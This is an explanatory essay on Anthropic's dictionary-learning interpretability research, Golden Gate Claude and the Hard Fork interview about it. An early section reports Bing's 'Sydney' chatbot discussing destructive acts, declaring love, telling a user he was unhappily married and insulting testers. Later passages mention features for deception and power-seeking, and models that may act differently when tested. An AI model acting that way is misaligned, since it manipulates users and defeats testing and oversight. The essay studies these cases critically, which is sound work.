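# Hard Fork on Anthropic's interpretability research and "Golden Gate Claude"

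## The black-box problem before May 2024

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had found millions of recognisable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its large language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). For a day it also let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge turned up so far that, as the software developer Simon Willison wrote, the bridge was likely to appear in the answer to any question. On 31 May the podcast Hard Fork interviewed the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson about the work, which The New York Times, the show's publisher, billed as a major breakthrough. The segment is worth studying because it brought a technical result to a general audience and because the hosts drew conclusions that can be checked against later events.

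Hard Fork is a technology podcast. Its hosts in 2024 were Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, and Casey Newton, who ran the technology newsletter Platformer. Neither is a machine-learning researcher, but Roose had a personal reason to care about what goes on inside a chatbot.

### Sydney

On the night of 14 February 2023, after a Valentine's Day dinner, Roose tested the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and was then available only to journalists and other testers. The conversation lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that it began tamely, with questions about which abilities the chatbot lacked and wished it had. Then he brought up Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of a person that hides secret desires, and asked the chatbot about its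 own. The chatbot replied with a monologue about destructive acts. Later the conversation turned to stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus.

The chatbot also gave its name as Sydney and spent roughly the last third of the conversation declaring its love for Roose. According to the transcript, it told him he was "not happily married", a phrase that Fortune (2023) quoted. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider and then declared its love again, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023).

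Roose had more or less asked for some of this, since a text predictor prompted to describe its shadow self is likely to produce dark text. The romance is harder to explain by the prompt, and other testers got strange behaviour in other ways. Matt O'Brien, a reporter at the Associated Press, got insults about his looks and then comparisons to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, also published a bizarre conversation, and Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) reported it alongside Roose's. One user who asked for cinema times for the second *Avatar* film got repeated claims that the year was still 2022, and then a demand for an apology.

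Roose took his transcript to Microsoft before publishing, and he thought the company was "clearly surprised". Microsoft said publicly that long conversations could make the chatbot behave erratically, as Hector reported in *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. The company capped the number of replies in a conversation, first at about 11 by Roose's recollection and then at five, and later loosened the limit. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected people to hold hours-long personal conversations with a search engine, and that the bad cases were a handful among a million testers.

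That may be true, but it only covers when the chatbot went wrong and how to keep users away from those conditions, not why a long conversation should drift towards love rather than gibberish or some other subject. Microsoft's executives offered no such reason in public, and WHYY reported that even AI scholars were unsure how and why chatbots produce such replies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, guessed that the training text included material from some dark corners of the internet. That is a reasonable guess about where the replies might have come from, but the same training text was also behind the rake advice, so it doesn't explain the drift towards love.

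### Why nobody could look it up

When ordinary software goes wrong, an engineer can usually trace the fault to code that somebody wrote. A language model's code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's behaviour comes from those numbers, which no person chose.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains how language models are made. A model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Engineers don't know which values will work, so they start with random ones. They feed the model a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model can write a sonnet or plan a holiday, without anyone having written rules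 for doing so. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, because you can water the plant and weed around it without knowing how it works.

A language model is a black box even though the company that owns it can see everything inside it. Researchers with access can read every parameter and record what each internal part does in response to any prompt. The equivalent for a brain would be a perfect wiring map and an electrode on every cell, and neuroscientists have nothing close to that. Yet the recordings do not explain the model's responses, or even let anyone predict how it will respond to the next prompt.

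According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, most people in the field thought for decades that trying to understand the inside of a neural network was hopeless. He credits Chris Olah, who later led Anthropic's interpretability work, with one of the first systematic attempts to do it. This research area, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain what a network computes by studying its internal parts. Researchers can read the numbers inside a model, and they can also change a number while the model is running and see what happens to the output. Changing a number gives much better evidence about what a part does than observing when the part is active.

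Even that sort of evidence can be misleading. Quanta Magazine describes cases where researchers had strong grounds for thinking that a model stored a fact in one place, but then changed the fact by altering a different part of the model. Some models contain several separate clusters of parts that do the same job. In others, when researchers switched one part off, other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. It would therefore have been hard to stop Sydney's behaviour by finding a single part responsible for it and switching that part off.

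### Neurons that mean several things at once

The obvious parts of a language model to study are its neurons. A neuron is a simple unit that takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, called its activation, which changes with the text the model is processing. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 activations for each word or piece of a word. Researchers mean a list like this when they talk about a model's internal state.

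Occasionally a neuron in a language model stands for one idea, but most don't. If they all did, you could label them and read off the model's "thoughts". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model of Anthropic's, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that a web browser sends to a website), so knowing that it is active tells you very little.

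Anthropic's leading explanation is a hypothesis called superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts to represent. The first concept could switch on neuron one, the second could switch on neuron two, and the third could switch on both about halfway. The pattern shows which concept is present as long as only one comes up at a time. If the first two come up together, the result looks like a strong signal for the third, and the network makes a mistake. Such collisions are rare in real text because almost every concept is absent from almost every sentence, so the network can store many more concepts with only occasional mistakes.

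In this picture, the natural unit of meaning is a pattern of activity across many neurons that tends to appear when the model handles a particular concept. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. A feature's activation measures how strongly the pattern is present at a given moment.

Anthropic tried to build a model whose neurons each had a single meaning, and Bricken and colleagues explain why they gave up. Forcing very few neurons to be active at once got rid of superposition, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. Their toy example has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model gets that one right and faces a three-way guess in the others. If it fires in either of the first two, the model always faces a two-way guess. On the usual measure of prediction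 error, the neuron with one meaning scores about 0.8 and the neuron with two scores about 0.7. Training rewards better prediction, so it favours the neuron with mixed meanings. The researchers concluded that they would have to work with models as they are and separate the meanings after training.

### Towards Monosemanticity

Dictionary learning is the tool for untangling these activations. For each word, a layer produces a list of 512 activations. Dictionary learning looks for a fixed set of patterns, each also 512 numbers long, so that adding a few of them at the right strengths roughly reproduces the list. The same set has to work for every word in every text. This set is the "dictionary", and its patterns are the candidate features.

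If the dictionary has more entries than there are neurons, there are endless ways to build any given list. Requiring that only a few entries be active at a time makes the problem solvable in principle, but computer scientists believe no fast method can find the exact answer in every case.

Anthropic settled for an approximation, a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder. It is trained to convert the model's internal state into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original state from that list. Training penalises bad reconstructions and too much feature activity. The team had tried some of the more sophisticated methods and chose this weaker one partly because it can handle enormous amounts of data. They also worried that a cleverer algorithm might find patterns that the language model itself cannot use.

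Bricken and colleagues published the results on 4 October 2023. Josh Batson, who later appeared on Hard Fork, was among the core contributors. They used a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons in the part they studied. They ran text through it, collected 8 billion samples of its internal state, and trained autoencoders with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. They focused most of their close analysis on one dictionary of 4,096 features.

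Many of the features made sense to a human reader. One responded to Arabic script, another to Hebrew, another to DNA sequences, and another to base64, a way of writing computer files in ordinary characters. These features mostly track the kind of text on the page, and they don't come close to explaining why a chatbot would declare its love.

The researchers also checked whether the features' effects on the model's output matched their labels. This was an independent test because the autoencoder had learned the features only from the model's internal states, with no information about how those states affect the output. The effects matched the labels for several features, and the paper argues in detail that these features are working parts of the model that correspond to no single neuron.

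The paper acknowledges that the team found no satisfactory metric for how well an autoencoder was working. It reports that more training data made the features sharper, but calls this a subjective judgement. It also takes no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers impose afterwards. Similar features did appear in different models, which is some evidence that they are real. I think the paper provides decent evidence that the method finds something real in a tiny model, but not yet that it finds everything that matters there.

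Size was another problem. Bricken and colleagues called the model they studied "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", and it was too simple to be useful as a chatbot. The range of possible internal states grows exponentially as models get bigger. The dictionaries have to grow as well, and each one takes computing power to train. Willison (2023), writing four days after publication, thought that Anthropic appeared to have made a major breakthrough, and quoted the company's summary, which mentioned small models and "a path" to understanding complex ones. In October 2023, it was still an open question whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

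### Hard Fork's first look inside the box

Hard Fork took up the subject on 20 October 2023, sixteen days after the paper came out. In its description of the episode, *Peering Into A.I.’s Black Box* (2023), The New York Times called AI models black boxes that turn a prompt into nearly anything, from a sonnet to a legal brief full of lies, and promised a look at three ways researchers were opening them up. The hour-long episode also covered the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism manifesto and included an interview with Brent Seales, a computer scientist who uses AI to read a 2,000-year-old scroll.

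The Times did not list the three ways. One was probably a Stanford University ranking, because the episode's reading list includes an article by Roose on learning more about how AI works. *Maybe We Will Finally Learn More About How A.I. Works* (mlwgraham, 2023), a blog post for the Transparency Policy Project, describes Roose's report on the Stanford project, which grades large AI systems for transparency on a 100-point scale. In the first round, Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the project, scored ten leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on 100 indicators, and the average score was 37.

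The Stanford index measures what companies choose to disclose, so a company can fix a low score by publishing more. But Microsoft could have published everything it knew about Sydney without answering Roose's question. *Towards Monosemanticity* was aimed at that kind of question, and it was recent enough to be an obvious candidate for one of the other two slots. The Times's description mentions neither the paper nor Anthropic, so it does not show whether Roose and Newton discussed the method seven months before Batson came on the show.

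## What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and how Golden Gate Claude worked

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that sparse autoencoders, which Bricken and colleagues had tried on a one-layer toy model, also find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Josh Batson was again a co-author. The team published the paper on Anthropic's research site on 21 May 2024 and added it to arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers, in May 2026. They studied the version of Sonnet that customers were using at the time. Anthropic kept the model's size secret, so outsiders can only guess how large the new dictionaries are compared with the model.

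### Three dictionaries for one layer

As text passes through a model like Sonnet, each layer reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. The team recorded this list for each token (a word or piece of a word), but only halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract ideas. The list is also shorter than a layer's set of neurons, so the training takes less compute.

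Call one of these lists **x**. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns **x** into feature activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The activation of feature *i* is calculated by multiplying each number in **x** by a weight that belongs to that feature, adding up the products, and adding a constant. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree.

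The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild **x** from the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Each of the *F* features has a fixed pattern, a list of numbers as long as **x**. The decoder multiplies each pattern by that feature's activation, sums the results, and adds a list of constants. Since most activations are zero, most patterns add nothing to the sum.

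Training adjusts all the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i\|\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real list and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, weighted by λ, which the team set to 5. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's pattern. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the patterns huge.

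The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They first tested many combinations of dictionary size and training time that needed less computing power. The loss fell predictably as computing power increased, and they used this trend to plan the largest run. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. The rebuilt lists captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so up to 35% of the variation in Sonnet's middle layer lies outside the dictionary.

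Many features in the largest dictionary were also dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million live features in the largest.

Anthropic's public summary said the company had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented in the model, which slightly overstates the finding. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper, says that just under half of the units seem interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. The paper prefers the neutral word "feature", though it says many features may well correspond to concepts such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge. Other features are harder to call concepts, such as those in Sonnet that respond to a particular position in a list, whatever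 the list contains.

Still, the features are much easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote an explanation of each one and then used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Because the sample was random, this result is better evidence about the whole dictionary than any striking example.

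### The bridge feature

The most famous feature has the label 34M/31164353, which gives its dictionary and its number. The team called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature because nearly all the passages that activate it most strongly mention the bridge. It responds more weakly to similar bridges and to other tourist attractions and monuments.

To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score roughly 1,000 pieces of text that activate the feature, from 0 (the feature has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Texts that activated the feature strongly scored very high, and those that activated it weakly scored much lower.

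The bridge feature responds to other languages as well as English. The team fed Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each case, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder on text alone. This suggests that Sonnet itself combines pictures and words in one internal pattern, which the autoencoder picked up.

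Features with similar patterns tend to have related meanings. Near the bridge feature, the team found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist spots abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. The smallest has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven.

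That makes it slightly misleading to say that Sonnet stores the concept of the bridge in a single place. When the model processes the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature is the most active, but the next four most active features respond to the word "bridge" in various languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

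This evidence shows only what the feature responds to. To test its effects, the team forced the feature on while the model answered questions unrelated to the bridge. With the feature at 10 times its highest recorded activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally replies that it is an AI model and has none. In Anthropic's example, with the feature turned up, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". As with the toy model, this test was an independent check on the feature's label.

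The method also found features for things more abstract than landmarks. One responds to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responds to division by zero and other programming errors. When the team increased the feature's activation on correct code, Sonnet made up an error message. When they set it well below zero on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

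### How clamping works

Researchers call this kind of intervention feature steering, and fixing a feature at a chosen value is called clamping. The procedure in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has four steps:

1. Run the model up to the middle layer and pass its internal state through the autoencoder.
2. Subtract the rebuilt state from the real one, and keep the difference (the error).
3. Set the chosen feature to a fixed value, leave the other features alone, and rebuild the state again.
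4. Add the error back and let the remaining layers run on the result.

The team did this at every token, including those in the user's question. Adding the error back matters because the dictionary misses so much, and leaving that out would also degrade every clamped answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has three numbers instead of thousands and the dictionary has two features. The recipe feature has the pattern (1, 0, 0), and the bridge feature has the pattern (0, 0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses these patterns as its weights and subtracts 0.1 from each total, and the decoder adds no constants. A user asks for a pretzel recipe, and the state at one token is (2.1, 0.3, −0.1).

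For the recipe feature, the encoder computes 2.1 − 0.1 = 2. For the bridge feature, it computes 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0, so that feature is off. Suppose the bridge feature's highest recorded activation is 1. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum sets it to 10, which adds 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 6, 8) to the rebuilt state.

| Step | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
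| Real state | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Rebuilt from the features | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Rebuilt with the bridge feature at 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| New state, with the error added back | 2.1 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The recipe signal keeps its old strength, but the later layers now also receive a bridge signal five times as strong. You would expect them to produce a recipe that mentions the bridge a lot. If the user had asked about the bridge, the feature might already have been at 0.8, and clamping would still have set it to exactly 10.

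The team usually had to go beyond a feature's natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while clamping changes only one. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever.

Clamping differs from prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt, such as an instruction to pretend to be a bridge, adds text that the model processes like any other. Fine-tuning trains the model further on extra examples, which permanently changes its parameters. Clamping changes only the model's internal state during a run, so removing the clamp restores the original model.

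Researchers had already steered models by taking the average internal state on texts with some quality, subtracting the average on texts without it, and adding the difference to the model's internal state as it ran. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with their own on seven concepts, computing each difference from only a handful of examples. The older method worked about as well on two concepts and failed to steer usefully on the other five. But the team had picked the seven because feature steering worked on them, and they acknowledge that the older method may do as well or better with more examples. The dictionary's clearer advantage is that researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

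### Twenty-four hours in public

Two days after the paper, on 23 May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of Sonnet on its website, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products. Users of claude.ai could click a small bridge logo to talk to "Golden Gate Claude". Anthropic said the goal was to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". It also said that being able to find and change features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

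Anthropic reported that if a user asked how to spend $10, Golden Gate Claude would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". He also asked for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe, and the ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. One step called for a hot air balloon or a helicopter, but the recipe still had flour, sugar and chocolate chips, numbered steps and a cheerful last line. An on-screen notice told users not to expect reasonable answers.

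Anthropic took the model down after 24 hours. The company does not appear to have published how strongly it amplified the feature in the public version. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's follow-up study that October gives a figure. The factor of 10 comes from the experiment in the paper, and the public version may have used a different factor.

The missing number matters because Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". It changed only one feature out of millions, but it affected more than the topic of conversation. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from users, including one who complained that the model was misreading questions as well as changing the subject, and wished for a slider to turn the feature down. If the demo followed the paper's procedure, the clamp also applied while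 the model processed the question, which could explain the misreading. The clamp's strength may also have contributed. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 other features in Sonnet and found that accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell sharply beyond a steering factor of 5 in either direction.

### What the dictionary misses

Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. The team estimates that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. The rebuilt state can still contain information about a concept without its own feature,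 because a few broader features can sometimes identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

The team thinks the set of features it found is probably orders of magnitude short of complete. With their current methods, finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. Some features may also be spread across several layers, so a dictionary for the middle layer would capture only part of them. And a list of features does not explain how the model gets from one to the next.

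The scoring problem from the 2023 paper also remained. Templeton and colleagues state that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations, so a dictionary with a lower loss does not necessarily describe the model more accurately.

The researchers are just as cautious about the features that drew the most attention from people worried about AI, which relate to deception, bias, power-seeking, dangerous content and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Clamping these features changes Sonnet's behaviour accordingly, but a model trained on many stories about liars should have a feature for lying whether or not it lies. The researchers also say the work does not show that any of these features are useful for safety.

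### Does the label fit?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". It points out that the feature is usually active at low strength, when the text typically has nothing to do with the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. Based on a by-eye reading of Anthropic's graph, the post estimates that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes an extreme case and leaves out most of what water does.

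Templeton and colleagues had reported the same pattern and were less worried by it. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and those fit the label well. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they found that rounding them down to zero can make features more specific without making the rebuilt states much worse. Some weak activations also make sense, such as those on other San Francisco landmarks. One commenter on the LessWrong post said that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, but that the small ones still matter.

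The low activations are irrelevant for Golden Gate Claude because Anthropic chose the feature's strength and set it high, but they are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a warning. The LessWrong post gives the example of shutting down an AI whenever its code-error feature becomes active. A low threshold would constantly trigger shutdowns on text without errors, while a high one would miss some real errors. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present, so nobody could say how many errors would be missed.

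One of the paper's experiments also showed that a feature can strongly influence Sonnet's answer without being among the most active. The team had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off features one at a time to see which pushed it towards "Sacramento". The five most influential were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which make sense as steps towards the answer. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and California was 97th. This ranking compares different features, so both activations may still have been high for those particular features, and the team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked. Even so, someone who looked only at the ten most active features would have missed both.

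## How Roose's article and the podcast explained the research

Roose covered *Scaling Monosemanticity* in The New York Times on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published it. Ten days later, he and Newton had Batson on Hard Fork to explain it. Few readers or listeners will ever read the paper itself, so what they learned about it depended on Roose's wording and Batson's analogies.

### The article

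Roose's headline was *A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious*. He presented the research as good news because it might help solve the black-box problem and give companies better control over their models. His sources included Chris Olah, who led the research, and Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor who was not one of the paper's authors. Andreas compared the work to medicine, where learning the basics of how people work has helped cure diseases. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* repeated the remark as a reason to hope that companies would soon have much more control over their AI.

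Olah told Roose that many challenges remained, but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He probably meant scale, since the Sonnet results had removed much of the worry that dictionary learning would only work on toy models.

According to Roose's later account on the podcast, Olah also acknowledged that the roughly 10 million features his team had found might be a small fraction of the total. He said there could be hundreds of millions or even billions, and that finding them all would cost far more than building the model had.

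Perrigo (2024) heard much the same from Olah and Amodei in interviews for *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, which Time published on the same day. Amodei compared the method to an MRI scan, which lets a doctor look at a patient's brain instead of interviewing the patient. Perrigo also reported that the researchers had found far fewer features than the model contained, and had yet to show they could use features reliably to make a model safer.

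### The argument over hype

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who had written a long series of posts on interpretability for engineers, responded on the day of publication. He suspected that Anthropic had "orchestrated" the Times article to appear alongside the paper, though he found the article's criticism of the work's limits helpful.

He was probably right about the timing. Two publications had interviews with Anthropic's staff ready on the day, so the company must have briefed reporters in advance. But companies and scientific journals routinely brief reporters early, which gives them time to call someone like Andreas.

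Casper's more serious charge was "safety washing", that Anthropic might be using the research to earn a reputation for safety rather than to make models safer. He complained of hand-picked examples, sweeping claims and many promotional posts with every paper, and he pointed out that Anthropic did not put this work through peer review.

On 5 May, Casper had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, each with a probability. By his own count, the paper fulfilled three. He scored it by adding 1 − *p* for each prediction it fulfilled and subtracting *p* for each it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had given. The total was −0.74, which means he had expected about 3.7 achievements and got three. That is a milder disappointment than "safety washing" suggests. He was bothered that the paper didn't show sparse autoencoders doing a practical job at least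 as well as rival methods.

Some people who replied thought this was too harsh. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model, which independent researchers couldn't test themselves, though they could run many of Casper's experiments. Another asked why steering didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that the team had chosen to show changes that the features happened to make possible. He said a fairer test would start with a fixed list of changes, make them with features, and compare the results with fine-tuning and other methods. He conceded that the comparison would be awkward, because a dictionary needs so much computing power before anyone can use it.

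The sharpest exchange was about a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had helped cause this claim. One commenter called that unfair, citing doubts stated in the paper about whether its measures captured what mattered. The commenter also quoted Olah's remark about the challenges ahead from Roose's article, which Casper had suspected of being publicity. Another commenter said the firm was lying and that nobody had misled it. Casper accepted these points as "basically fair", but he still wanted researchers to write defensively, since a line like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" is easy to misuse.

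Mowshowitz thought Casper was a useful corrective for people who had become overexcited, but that he was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard. Casper was asking whether the technique beat the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether it worked at all and what it could do. Mowshowitz was confident that the researchers cared about safety, but less happy with how the company presented their results. One of the authors assured him that the examples were not cherry-picked. Anthropic had also published 1,000 randomly chosen features from each of the three dictionaries, so readers could check for themselves. Mowshowitz judged Roose's article reasonably accurate, but worried that it overstated the result's importance and how much progress it represented.

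### "Mapped the mind"

That worry applies more to the podcast. In The New York Times' transcript of the episode, *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check*, Roose introduces the segment as "actual good news" and tells listeners that Anthropic has "basically mapped the mind" of Claude 3.

The phrase came from the company, which titled its public summary *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. In the text, Anthropic was more careful and described "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states halfway through its computation. The map covered one layer of one model in the Claude 3 family. Axios gave its article an equally bold headline, *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), but said in the first sentence that the researchers had mapped "portions" of the mind. Nobody on Hard Fork mentioned layers, so a listener couldn't have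 known that the map left out most of the model.

Batson might have been expected to add this, since he was a co-author. The New York Times' official description of the episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check*, lists only him as a guest. Roose had called Andreas for the article, but the episode had no outside researcher to put Casper's objections to Batson. Newton and Roose asked good questions and sometimes tempered each other's enthusiasm with a joke, but they depended on Batson for the technical answers.

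### Green lights, a trellis and Tylenol

Roose began by asking what people did and didn't understand about language models. Batson said you can open the black box, but all you find inside is numbers. He compared them to thousands of green lights "flashing like crazy". Different inputs make different lights flash, and nobody knows what the patterns mean. This is a better picture than the usual black box, which suggests that the inside is hidden. Batson later explained that each light is a neuron. The main simplification is that the lights are either on or off, whereas a neuron's activation varies in strength, and the strength matters.

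Newton wondered how anyone could build something so useful without knowing how it worked. Batson answered that models "are grown more than they are programmed". In his analogy, the training data is the soil, the architecture (the fixed arrangement of the model's parts) is a trellis, and training is the light. The plant curls up the trellis in ways that no gardener specified. Wattenberg made the same point with tomatoes, but Batson's analogy also includes the structure that engineers choose for the model to grow on.

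The analogy makes training sound less directed than it is. Every adjustment to the parameters pushes the model towards better predictions, and Anthropic further trained Sonnet to behave like a helpful assistant. Batson's remark that "you didn't like tell it what to do" is true of how the model works inside but much less true of how it behaves.

Roose then asked why any of this was a problem, since nobody fully understands how Tylenol or some kinds of anaesthesia work and people use them anyway. Batson liked the comparison but replied that both can kill people, which is why the drug industry does so much research into what makes some drugs safe and others dangerous. He described interpretability as the biology that would help make the medicine better.

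It's a good reply, and close to what Andreas had told Roose for the article. But it leaves out how people learned that Tylenol is safe at normal doses. Much of that knowledge came from trials and long experience, without a full account of the mechanism. AI companies can also test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, but a model, unlike a pill, might behave differently because it is being tested. Olah made a stronger case for looking inside when he told Perrigo that researchers might one day be able to tell models that are safe from models that only appear safe.

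### Letters, words and "just a few" patterns

To explain the method, Batson went back to the lights. Researchers once hoped that each light would stand for one idea, such as code, cats, or Casey Newton. This was wrong, and in hindsight he thought it was like trying to understand English by asking what the letter C means. Dictionary learning works out how the letters combine into words. Anthropic used the same comparison in its summary and extended it to sentences. Neurons combine into features as letters combine into words, and features combine into internal states as words combine into sentences.

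The analogy shows why single neurons were the wrong place to look. Batson also used it to explain that the finished dictionary has no definitions. At the end of training, he said, "you've got the words, but you don't know what they mean". The researchers then search through text to see when each pattern appears and infer its meaning from that.

The comparison to a written sentence leaves out that features share neurons, whereas letters sit side by side. A closer comparison would be a page with every word of the sentence printed in the same spot, some in darker ink than others. Batson said the team had to capture hundreds of millions or billions of internal states to learn how to separate the features.

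He also told the hosts that the model's state at any time could be represented as "just a few" of these patterns. Templeton and colleagues found an average of up to 300 active features for each token. That is only about one in 40,000 of the dictionary's live features, but it is still a lot to read. A listener who took "just a few" to mean a handful would underestimate the work that remains after the dictionary is finished.

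### Ten million features and a ghost

Roose said that, according to the paper, the team had identified about 10 million features "that correspond to real concepts that we can understand". The paper doesn't give that number. It reports about 12 million live features in the largest dictionary. The 10 million figure probably came from Roose's interview with Olah. GZERO Media repeated the figure and attributed it to Anthropic's blog post, which gives only "millions".

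The figure of 10 million is a little low as a count of live features, but probably much too high as a count of concepts that people can understand. If just under half of the features are interpretable, as the philosophical paper on propositional interpretability says, the number is below 6 million. Batson did not dispute the figure and went on to examples.

Batson mentioned features for scientists such as Rosalind Franklin, for chemical elements and for styles of poetry. One of his favourites was a feature for inner conflict, which sits near features for romantic breakups, political tensions and catch-22s. He thought this closeness might explain why models are good at analogies, and that a model which puts a breakup near a diplomatic standoff "has understood something deeper" about tension in relationships. His explanation is a guess, because Templeton and colleagues found that these features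 are close together but did not test whether Sonnet uses that closeness to make analogies.

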